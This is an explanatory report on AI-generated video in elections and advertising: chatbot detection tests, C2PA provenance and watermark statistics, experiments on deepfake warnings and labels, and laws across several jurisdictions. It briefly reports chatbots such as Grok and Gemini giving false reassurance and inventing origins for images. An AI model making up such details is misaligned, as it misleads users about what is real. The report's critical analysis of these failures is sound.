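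In the same study, all six chatbots tested on written claims rejected false stories about elections, even when pressed. Chatbots can draw on years of published rebuttals of claims about rigged voting machines, but nobody has written about a picture made a minute ago.

In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report failure rates for video from a NewsGuard test published in January. They asked three chatbots two questions about each of 20 Sora videos, with and without Sora's visible logo.

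| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo | Disclosed that it could not detect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The chatbots seem to have relied heavily on the logo and sometimes misinterpreted it. Grok, for example, attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated.

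The failure rates count refusals to answer as failures, although a refusal is more helpful than false reassurance. The test also included no real videos, so a chatbot that labeled every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The results are good evidence that these chatbots missed fakes, but do not measure how well they tell fakes from real footage.

Chatbots do better when they look for marks or find a fact-check. Norden said that after a California law on marking AI content took effect on 2 August, Gemini was the only chatbot in the study to use metadata (information stored with a file), which improved its answers. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots still weren't looking for the marks in October. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that one Gemini model and Grok correctly rejected AI images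 of Earth once they could draw on its articles, but two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.

A chatbot that correctly identifies an AI image may still give made-up details about its origin. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) gave Gemini an AI image of Donald Trump and Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the McDonald's mascot. Gemini's answer correctly labelled the image artificial, but also stated that someone had added Grimace to a genuine photograph from March 2024. Novak found no such photograph.

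### Signed provenance data

Provenance data records how a file came to exist. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. If the fake bulletin had come from a generator that follows the standard, the process would have been roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes a record stating that AI made the video, and with which tool.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the contents of the file, and adds it to the record. Changing the video changes the hash.
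3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the matching public key to the company.
4. The editor's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the public key and looks up whether it trusts the certificate's issuer.

If someone later trims the clip in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add another signed record that refers to the first one. Some cameras sign their recordings too, so a news agency can show which device a picture came from and what staff changed afterwards.

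A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the record and that the signed content has not changed since. The record may still be false or incomplete, so the editor has to trust the company to describe its own software accurately and keep its key safe. A signed camera recording can also mislead if actors staged the scene or if the recording stops before a crucial sentence, as in the hypothetical cut of James Talarico's border remark.

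Provenance data is easy to lose. Apps and websites often make a new, smaller copy of a video without this data, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* suggests that social media companies use provenance markers as one signal when deciding which civic content to recommend, but this could work only if the markers survive the upload.

### Reading an invisible watermark

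A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when an app discards the record stored with the file. Imagine that a generator makes 1,000 small patches of a frame very slightly lighter or darker according to a secret list. Software that has the list counts how many patches match it. In an unmarked video, about 500 will match by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

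If the software reports a watermark only when at least 600 patches match, it would wrongly flag about one in seven billion unmarked frames, because 600 is 6.3 standard deviations above their average. A marked frame might match in 950 patches at first and 700 after compression, still well above the cut-off.

If heavier damage leaves only 550 matches, the software will miss the watermark. Lowering the cut-off to 550 would catch it, but would also cause roughly 870 false alarms per million unmarked frames.

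A detector can combine the results from many frames of a video. If the watermark shifts the result by half a standard deviation in each frame, the combined shift over 240 frames is 0.5 × √240, or about 7.7 standard deviations. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are alike, so the real gain is smaller.

SynthID, the watermark that Google introduced in 2023, uses trained networks instead of a simple list of patches, but detection still depends on a threshold for signal strength. Google opened SynthID.com on 7 October 2026, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can check an image or video. Novak reports that the watermark survives cropping, but that the site can recognise only content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

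The theoretical seven-billion-to-one odds against a watermark detector flagging a real picture cover only chance matches, not software faults. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The posters may not have known about an earlier edit, or the tool may have been wrong.

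A "made or edited" result could also come from either an invented scene or a genuine photograph with an AI-retouched background, although these would mislead people to very different degrees.

Other companies' detectors also have gaps. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a study of 13 companies, done with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every test image made with that company's own AI tool.

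### What a missing mark means

Ordinary copying can strip signed provenance data, while a watermark usually survives copying but can fade under heavy compression or editing. Neither helps identify video from a generator that adds no mark, and the developer of an open-weights model cannot make users keep the marking step. People who want to deceive can also try to remove a mark. Missing provenance data leaves no sign that it existed, and a watermark too damaged to read looks much like no watermark.

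C2PA allows companies to combine watermarks with signed records. A watermark can contain an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so software can recover the record after an app has discarded it. This makes accidental loss less of a problem, but it doesn't help identify videos from generators that never add a mark.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a video is real. Suppose again that 5% of uploads are AI-made, that 60% of those still have a readable mark, and that real videos have none. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that a video is AI-made from 5% to about 2.1%. But people who mean to deceive will avoid marks if they can. If only 5% of their videos still have one, finding no mark lowers the chance from 5% to about 4.8%.

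SynthID.com handles this uncertainty fairly well. When Novak uploaded an image made by Grok, the site reported no SynthID watermark and warned that a company outside the scheme might have made the image. Users may still take "not detected" to mean "real".

A genuine mark also doesn't show whether a video's message is true. A mark on the El-Sayed ad would only have confirmed the disclaimer. A health agency's film about a virus could have the same kind of mark and be accurate throughout.

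### What each method can establish

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | What finding nothing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that examines picture and sound | The clip resembles known AI video | Whether this is a false alarm, and whether the message is true | Little, especially with a new generator |
| Check of the event against known facts | The event did or did not happen as shown | Whether AI made the footage | The event may be too recent or obscure to check |
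| Chatbot that does not read marks | Very little | Almost everything | Nothing |
| Visible logo | The clip probably came from that generator | Whether someone copied the logo | Nothing, since the generator may not add one or someone may have removed it |
| Signed provenance data | The key's holder signed this record, and the signed content has not changed since | Whether the record is honest and the scene genuine | Nothing, since copying often discards the record |
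| Invisible watermark | A participating company's tool very probably made or edited the file | How much AI changed, and whether the message is true | The tool may not add this watermark, or the signal may be too weak to read |

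## Does telling viewers that a video is AI-generated weaken its effect?

Viewers who learn that a video is AI-generated usually believe it less, but it still influences many of them. In experiments with fake confessions, about half of the people who saw a specific warning still judged the speaker guilty because of the video. Labels have hardly changed how persuasive a message is when it makes an argument instead of showing an event.

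An AI label is a notice that a video was made or altered with AI. Its purpose may be to inform viewers of the video's origin, to stop them believing something false, or to make the video less persuasive. Suppose Facebook had labelled the fake bulletin in which Catherine Connolly pulls out of the Irish presidential election. One viewer might learn that the newsreader was synthetic but still believe the news. Another might realise that Connolly was still running but come away feeling that her campaign was in trouble. The label would have informed both viewers of the video's origin but corrected only the second viewer's belief, and the video might still have influenced how either of them voted.

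### Warnings about a fake confession

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky report three preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and methods they published before collecting data. In the first two, 175 and then 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, seems to admit to taking a bribe. In the third, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that she had been seen eating a burger.

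Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the bribery experiments, a control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). A rating of 0 meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer if the only evidence is a fake.

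In the first experiment, guilt ratings averaged 0.87 among people who had read the warning and −0.40 in the control group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. In the second, the averages were 0.62 and −0.29, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations.

In the second experiment, people who watched the deepfake without a warning gave an average guilt rating of 2.14. The deepfake therefore raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 points with it, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. This estimate is rough because each of these groups had fewer than 50 people.

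In the burger experiment, ratings averaged 1.04 for the deepfake with a warning and 2.00 for a real video without one, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. No group watched a version without the confession, so the experiment can't show how much of the deepfake's effect remained.

The researchers also asked participants to explain their ratings. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

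| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Specific warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first experiment, deepfake | Not tested | Not tested | 53% |
| Bribe, second experiment, deepfake | 86% | 62% | 47% |
| Bribe, second experiment, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Burger, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Burger, real | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

In the two control groups, the figures were 12% and 10%.

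Distrust of the warning may explain part of the result, but not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to judge Carter guilty. In the burger experiment, 15 of 30 did the same.

A more serious objection is that Carter is fictional. Participants knew nothing else about him, and some may have answered as they would about a film character, whose crimes are real within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out, although none of the written explanations suggested such confusion.

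In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness names a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. Unlike an ordinary AI label, the warning also said that the content was "likely to be false". It lowered guilt ratings by roughly 0.76 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.50 in the other, as estimated from the paper's test statistics. But warned viewers still thought Whittaker guiltier than people who saw no video did.

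In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Combining the warning with the unfavorable introduction only halved the video's effect, compared with giving no warning and introducing the witness as a doctor.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning left participants without another explanation for the crime. They knew that someone had hit the victim and driven off, and Whittaker was the only suspect named. If so, this would be an example of the continued influence effect. The larger samples make the result more certain, but they don't answer the objection that the case was fictional.

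### Labels on arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on written messages. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written text about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

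About 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, its estimated effect was a gain of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the increase by more than about a fifth.

The researchers tested texts, corrected their factual errors, and chose issues on which few people hold strong views. The word "expert" may also have offset any distrust of AI. A plain "AI-generated" label on an emotional video could have a different effect.

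For *From AI labels to trust* (2026), Fu, Zhang and Zhang showed 617 people a five-minute Sora video about the Pomodoro method, a way of dividing work into short timed sessions. Half of them saw an AI label in the corner of the screen throughout. The label made the video seem less authentic, but it did not directly change how much people trusted the video or whether they intended to use or share its advice. Because the video was a lesson on a harmless subject, the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

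An AI label probably weakens a video more when it shows a fabricated event, because the footage is the evidence. Once viewers learn that no camera recorded Carter in the bar, they lose their only reason to think he took a bribe. But if an AI video argues that used cars are cheaper, the label has no bearing on whether that is true, so a viewer can sensibly ignore it and check the prices.

By the same reasoning, a label should matter a lot when an AI avatar poses as a satisfied customer, because an avatar has never used the product. It should matter less when a video works by ridicule or association. For example, viewers of the Citizens for Sanity video already know that James Talarico did not really sing in a dress, so they learn nothing new from a label.

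This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. They differed in medium, wording and what they measured, as well as in whether the message showed an event. A better test would put the same label on two videos about the same politician, one showing an invented scandal and the other arguing against a policy.

### What the label says

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online.

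Every label tested reduced belief in the post's claim, but not by much. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. In the second, a label stating both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw that label would believe the claim less than a random person who saw no label about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

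The "AI-generated" label did not significantly change how willing people were to share the post in either experiment. People also share things because they are funny or interesting, so a label can make them doubt a picture without stopping them from sharing it. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share.

Participants found the label "AI-generated" much more helpful than "false" or "misleading" for understanding how an image was made. A platform that only wants to tell people an image's origin therefore has good reason to use that label, but one that wants to limit false beliefs should also warn that the image may mislead. Someone must then judge whether the claim made with the image is false, which is harder and more contentious than finding out whether AI made it.

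### Disclaimers on political ads

The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation tested disclaimers in 2026 using an ad for an invented mayoral candidate. One version contained no AI, while the other had the same script but used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Each version ran with and without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence."

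Viewers' approval fell sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared on a campaign ad, and they became more distrustful even if the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. They also paid more attention to the ad, which seems to have made them examine it more critically. Viewers familiar with the technology reacted less strongly.

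Political consultants ran this study and have an interest in looser disclosure rules. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the fall in trust. The researchers chose the most generic disclaimer that state laws required, but the word "manipulated" may still have suggested dishonesty.

Labels may weaken commercial ads less than political ones. The research company MediaScience tested four ways of labelling video ads and found no decline in any measure of performance, although more viewers realised that AI had made the ads, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Shoppers may mind AI-generated video less than voters do, but the studies' different labels and ads could also explain the contrast.

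A label that makes people distrust an attack ad does not necessarily help the candidate being attacked. Before the 2024 election, New York University researchers showed people ads for invented candidates in county races. People rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ads had no label. Adding a label lowered their opinion of the attacker but did not improve their opinion of the target, as Scott Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The effects were small and appeared only when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party.

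If this still holds, a label slightly hurts the sponsor but does little to undo the harm to the target. The effect on the sponsor may be even smaller when an outside group pays for the ad. Voters who dislike the El-Sayed ad, for example, may blame Front Line Action, which is not on the ballot. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) suggests that the Talarico parody could make voters more sceptical of its claims about him. That is possible, but the NYU result provides no evidence that labels help the target.

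The NYU team tested the wording that two states required. Florida's label mentions generative AI, while Michigan's calls the video "manipulated" and says that it shows speech or conduct that did not occur. People who saw Michigan's label tended to assume that someone had used ordinary video editing. Michigan's wording is therefore worse at explaining how a video was made, but unlike Florida's, it tells viewers that the event never happened.

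### Missed labels, unlabelled fakes and real footage

A label has no effect on people who don't see it. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they missed the small banner below the picture, even though they had only one post to look at. Many viewers in the NYU and consultants' studies also missed the labels. By contrast, Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds. If only a third of viewers noticed a warning as strong as the one in the second bribery experiment, which lowered guilt ratings by 1.52 points, the average rating would fall by about 0.5 points.

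Larger labels solve this problem but make labelling mistakes more harmful. In the second bribery experiment, some people read a false warning that the real confession was a deepfake. Of these, 66% judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who had no warning. A politician who persuaded a platform to mislabel a genuine recording could benefit in the same way. In the burger experiment, however, mislabelling the real video made no significant difference.

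General warnings can also cast doubt on real footage. Telling people only that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to think the bribery video was fake, but it lowered guilt ratings from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

An accurate label can also make people doubt accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports this effect for headlines. A health agency that used AI only to translate a doctor's advice could face the same suspicion if its label did not explain what the AI had done.

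Labelling some fakes could also make unlabelled ones more believable, because viewers may assume that someone has checked everything without a label. The same paper describes earlier research in which marking some false news stories as false made unmarked ones seem more accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that AI labels could have a similar effect, but they could not test this because they showed each person only one post. Other studies suggest instead that labels make people warier of everything. Both effects could occur, with some viewers trusting unlabelled clips more and others less.

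Labels are most likely to give viewers false reassurance if honest advertisers use them and fraudsters do not. Viewers who learn to look for a label would then be least careful with the fraudsters' unlabeled videos, which are the most harmful.

### Fact-checks and removal

Most people who notice a prominent, specific label will probably understand that the video is AI-generated and lose some of their belief in an invented event. The experiments give little reason to expect the label to weaken a sound argument, stop people sharing the video or restore the target's reputation.

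A fact-check can do more than a label because it addresses the claim itself. Voters would learn from a label on the Connolly bulletin that AI made it, but they could learn from a fact-check that Connolly was still a candidate. If Spearing and colleagues are right about gaps in the story, a correction should work best when it supplies the missing fact, such as who was really driving the car. But fact-checks take time, and in the study of deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, they did not repair the politicians' reputations. General media literacy warnings had almost no effect in that study, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*.

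A warning shown before a video reaches viewers before they form an impression, whereas the disclaimer on Ken Paxton's Genesis ad appeared only after 20 seconds. Some platforms could cover a clip with a warning screen that viewers have to dismiss, which would be harder to miss than a banner. Neither of the teams that tested deepfake warnings compared showing the same warning before and after the video, so their results don't show how much the timing matters.

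Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should also consider having deepfakes removed or prohibited. Their experiments support this only indirectly, by showing that warnings don't prevent all of the harm. Removal protects people who have not yet seen the video, but not those who have, such as the people who saw the Connolly bulletin before Meta took it down. Wrongly removing a genuine recording is also worse than wrongly labelling it, because viewers can ignore a label but can't watch a deleted recording. Removal is therefore better suited to a video that falsely shows a candidate withdrawing on the eve of an election, which the candidate can disprove at once, than to a parody or a clip whose origin is still in doubt.

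## What do laws and companies require, and are the rules followed?

The European Union, China, India and South Korea all require marks or labels on many AI-generated videos. The United States has no federal disclaimer rule for AI in political ads. Most US states have passed their own laws, but judges have struck down or limited several of them to protect free speech. The large platforms also have labelling rules, but in a 2025 test they labelled only about 30% of the AI posts that journalists uploaded.

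### Marking by the maker of the generator

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December. MAGI-2 came out on 25 November, so it gets no extra time if Sand.ai offers it in the EU. Videos circulating before August don't need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026).

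The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) exempts standard editing such as noise reduction and minor colour correction, but not replacing a face or generating a realistic event that never happened.

Companies can show that they comply with Article 50 by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool that detects them (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the avatar company Synthesia (European Commission, 2026). Runway, Midjourney and xAI are not on the Commission's list. Neither are ByteDance and Kuaishou, which make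 Seedance and Kling, two of the generators that fooled viewers most often in tests. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 50, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

The legal duty applies to providers of finished AI systems, not to developers who release only a model. If someone builds a video app on an open-weight model, the app's provider, which may be a small firm unknown to regulators, is responsible for marking the videos it generates.

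According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the law also covers American companies whose output reaches users in the EU. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and for systems built into the largest platforms. National authorities handle most others. The AI Office can inspect companies' premises and must publish its decisions, but it has had almost no time to penalise anyone because the final deadline for marking passed only on 2 December.

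California has a similar law, also in force since 2 August. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the output and offer a free detection tool. China has required both a visible label and a hidden one in the file since September 2025.

### Disclosure by the publisher

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires people and organisations that use a generator professionally to label a "deep fake" as artificial. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label, so a mark that only software can read is not enough.

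The EU uses "deep fake" more broadly than most people do. An invented person or event counts if it could plausibly exist and might mislead viewers. The AI-generated women who cry in TikTok marketing for weight-loss apps would therefore need a label in the EU, although they depict nobody real. The guidelines give several examples from advertising and politics:

| Content | What the publisher must do |
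|---|---|
| A real car in front of an AI-generated background | Nothing, if the ad does not mislead people about the car |
| AI-generated mice arguing about cheese | Nothing |
| An AI-altered picture that mocks a politician's decisions | Disclose the AI in a way that doesn't spoil the joke |
| A synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product | Add a full label |
| An AI picture that makes a product look better than it is | Add a full label |

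The publisher's intentions don't matter. Under the guidelines, publishers should also consider children, older people and others in the likely audience who are easier to mislead. Viewers must receive the information by the time they first see the content. The notice on Ken Paxton's Genesis ad appeared after 20 seconds, which would have been too late in the EU.

Satire qualifies for the lighter rule only if it is obviously satire. The video of James Talarico singing in a dress would probably qualify. The salon scenes of Jon Ossoff are harder to classify, since they mocked him but looked like ordinary footage.

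In the United States, the rules depend on the state. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a disclaimer. FiftyPlusOne cites a count of at least 29 from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Wiley's count includes laws that let people sue over the use of their likeness, which may explain the difference.

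Many of these laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only material meant to harm a candidate. Citizens for Sanity announced its Talarico ad on 9 June, 147 days before the vote. Only 27% of the AI ads counted in the midterms had a disclaimer, but the law did not require one on many of the others, so this figure is not the compliance rate.

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose when a commercial ad uses a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-generated person who looks human but is not recognisable as anyone real. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, and it applies only if the advertiser knows that the performer is synthetic. An advertiser who makes this disclosure can still break the federal rule on testimonials, which forbids presenting the synthetic performer as a customer.

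South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires AI companies to tell users when realistic pictures, sound or video are artificial, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### No federal rule for political ads

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, voted three to two in July 2024 to propose a disclosure rule. It was only a proposal, though some descriptions treat it as law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would have required radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, to broadcast a disclosure and record it in their public files.

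Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner, voted against the FCC's proposal. In Carr (2024), *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, he objected to new controls on political speech so close to an election. According to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*, he also argued that Congress had not given the FCC the authority, and called the plan "a recipe for chaos" because the same ad would need a disclosure on television but not online. Carr has chaired the FCC since January 2025. Lawyers at Wiley wrote in June 2026 that federal law still did not regulate these ads.

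The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, also declined to write a new rule in 2024, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already covers AI. That ban mainly stops candidates and their staff from pretending to speak for an opponent, so it doesn't cover most attack ads. Federal law forbids television stations to censor candidates' own ads, but they can reject ads from outside groups such as Front Line Action.

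### Why US judges have blocked election laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech. Governments can punish fraud and defamation, but there is no general exception for lies. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive way to achieve the same aim.

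| Law | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2655 | Made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported | Struck down in August 2025 |
| California, AB 2839 | Let anyone who received deceptive election content sue | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Banned reckless distribution of deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Struck down in January 2026 |
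| Montana | Required disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content | Blocked for one political committee and its organiser |
| Minnesota | Banned deepfakes meant to influence elections | In force while lawsuits continue |

The Hawaii judgment gives the fullest account of the reasoning. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued over Act 191, which applied from February of each election year and carried criminal penalties. A video was legal if it had a disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text on screen, and cited the original source of any footage it altered.

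Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's disclaimer requirement for deceptive election deepfakes, in a judgment quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). She found that the law went beyond defamation and fraud because it punished a mere risk of harm to a candidate's prospects. She thought Hawaii could instead answer false videos with facts, teach voters to recognise them, or enforce its existing laws. She also found the law too vague, since speakers had to guess how risky their own jokes were and officials could enforce it against people whose views they disliked.

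Hawaii replied that deepfakes are realistic, stay in people's minds and spread too fast for corrections to work. The challengers' expert answered that written misinformation has the same properties. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help, but said it would cost more than a ban. Park rejected that argument because a state may not restrict speech just to save money.

The experiments with deepfakes partly support Hawaii's position, because fact-checks did not always repair a politician's reputation. But specific warnings didn't remove all of the harm either. Hawaii's disclaimer would probably have left much of the harm in place, which weakens the case for requiring satirists to include one.

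California's AB 2839 came from a similar dispute, over a parody ad that the YouTuber Christopher Kohls made with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), California argued that the law was narrow enough and had a constitutional safe harbour for satire. But satirists could use the safe harbour only if they added a disclaimer in the required format, according to HLLI, the legal group that represented Kohls. A disclaimer as large as the biggest text on screen could cover much of a parody and ruin the joke. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law and later struck it down.

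A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom defended California's laws by saying that "Satire remains alive and well in California" (Fortune, 2024). AB 2839 had an exemption for satire, though with a burdensome condition, and Mendez struck down AB 2655 because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Wiley's lawyers therefore oversimplify when they attribute the California and Hawaii rulings to missing exemptions for satire.

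The Montana order is much narrower. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters stopped officials from enforcing the state's law against the committee Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel, who coordinates its advertising. The law still applies to everyone else. The committee and Bartel had reason to fear prosecution because the state's campaign regulator had acted on complaints during the primary, according to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Watters found that the law is likely unconstitutional, but this finding is preliminary.

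Minnesota's ban has survived so far for procedural reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026 because one challenger, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask. The court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison* recounts that the trial judge threw out an expert's declaration for Minnesota's defence because AI had invented some of its citations. X Corp., which owns the social network X, has brought a separate challenge.

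Narrower laws have a better chance. Hawaii already bans knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when and where to vote. A law like that would cover the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly but not the Talarico parody. It would also apply to leaflets and phone calls, so it would not single out AI.

### Bans on manipulation and rights over a likeness

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

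A generator that made fake investment videos to defraud pensioners could meet all of these conditions, but fraud was already a crime. An attack ad would rarely meet them, because it is hard to prove that the ad changed a vote or that the changed vote was a significant harm. The ban is therefore unlikely to do much about ordinary political persuasion.

South Korea is stricter about elections. It prohibits campaigning with deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even with a disclaimer, which could have made them legal in Hawaii. Before those 90 days, it requires a label on them.

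Other laws give people rights over their face and voice. Tennessee extended such rights to voices in 2024. According to Wiley's lawyers, candidates in Montana and Virginia can sue over an AI imitation much as a company can sue over a stolen trademark, though some states exempt political campaigns. These rights could help a real doctor whose face is used to sell supplements without permission, but they don't apply if the doctor is invented, because no real person has been copied. A lawsuit is also too slow to stop a video released on the eve of an election.

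The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December, the ban has applied both to companies that sell a generator without reasonable safeguards and to people who use one to make such images.

### Labels on platforms

EU law requires platforms to do little about AI-generated video. The Commission's guidelines only encourage them to preserve the marks that generators add. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and labelling deepfakes is one measure they can choose. Vian Bakir, a professor of political communication, says in Kaddaoui's *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content* that labels can easily disappear as people share videos.

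China and India put more of the burden on platforms. Chinese platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and label any that have them. If they find no mark but detect signs of AI, they must label the upload as suspected AI content. In India, rules in force since 20 February 2026 require large platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label synthetic content. They also have only three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. This deadline could have limited the damage from a video like the Connolly bulletin, but it leaves little time to find out whether an order is justified. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data in uploaded files.

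Most large platforms already have voluntary rules. Meta announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic scenes. Google and Meta require political advertisers to disclose realistic AI content, and TikTok does not accept political ads.

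In 2025, journalists at the publication Indicator tested how well several large platforms label AI-generated content by uploading 516 AI-generated images and videos. Only about 30% received a label. Some of the unlabelled posts had been made with Google's and Meta's own generators, whose output those companies should have found easiest to recognise. Because the test included images, it doesn't give a precise rate for video alone.

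The Washington Post ran a smaller test in October 2025, using a Sora video that contained standard, signed provenance data. Its reporters uploaded the video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would not look. A single video can't establish a failure rate, but the provenance data meant that the platforms did not need to analyze the picture to identify this one as AI-generated.

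Both tests predate the EU and Californian marking requirements. More generators now have to mark their videos, so platforms have more marks to read. Labels will become more common only if platforms keep and display that information, which EU law doesn't directly require them to do.

### What the developers allow

Developers can block requests for deceptive videos. Before OpenAI closed Sora, it let users depict living people only if those people consented. OpenAI's rules on depicting the dead were looser, but in October 2025 it stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. TikTok's advertising tool and some Chinese models also reject requests that name or show real people.

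OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibited political campaigning and election interference. This rule is hard to apply to video because a generator cannot easily detect that a cheerful street scene will be used in an attack ad. Refusing prompts that name real people doesn't prevent videos of invented ones, such as a fake doctor. None of these rules binds someone who runs an open-weights model on their own computer.

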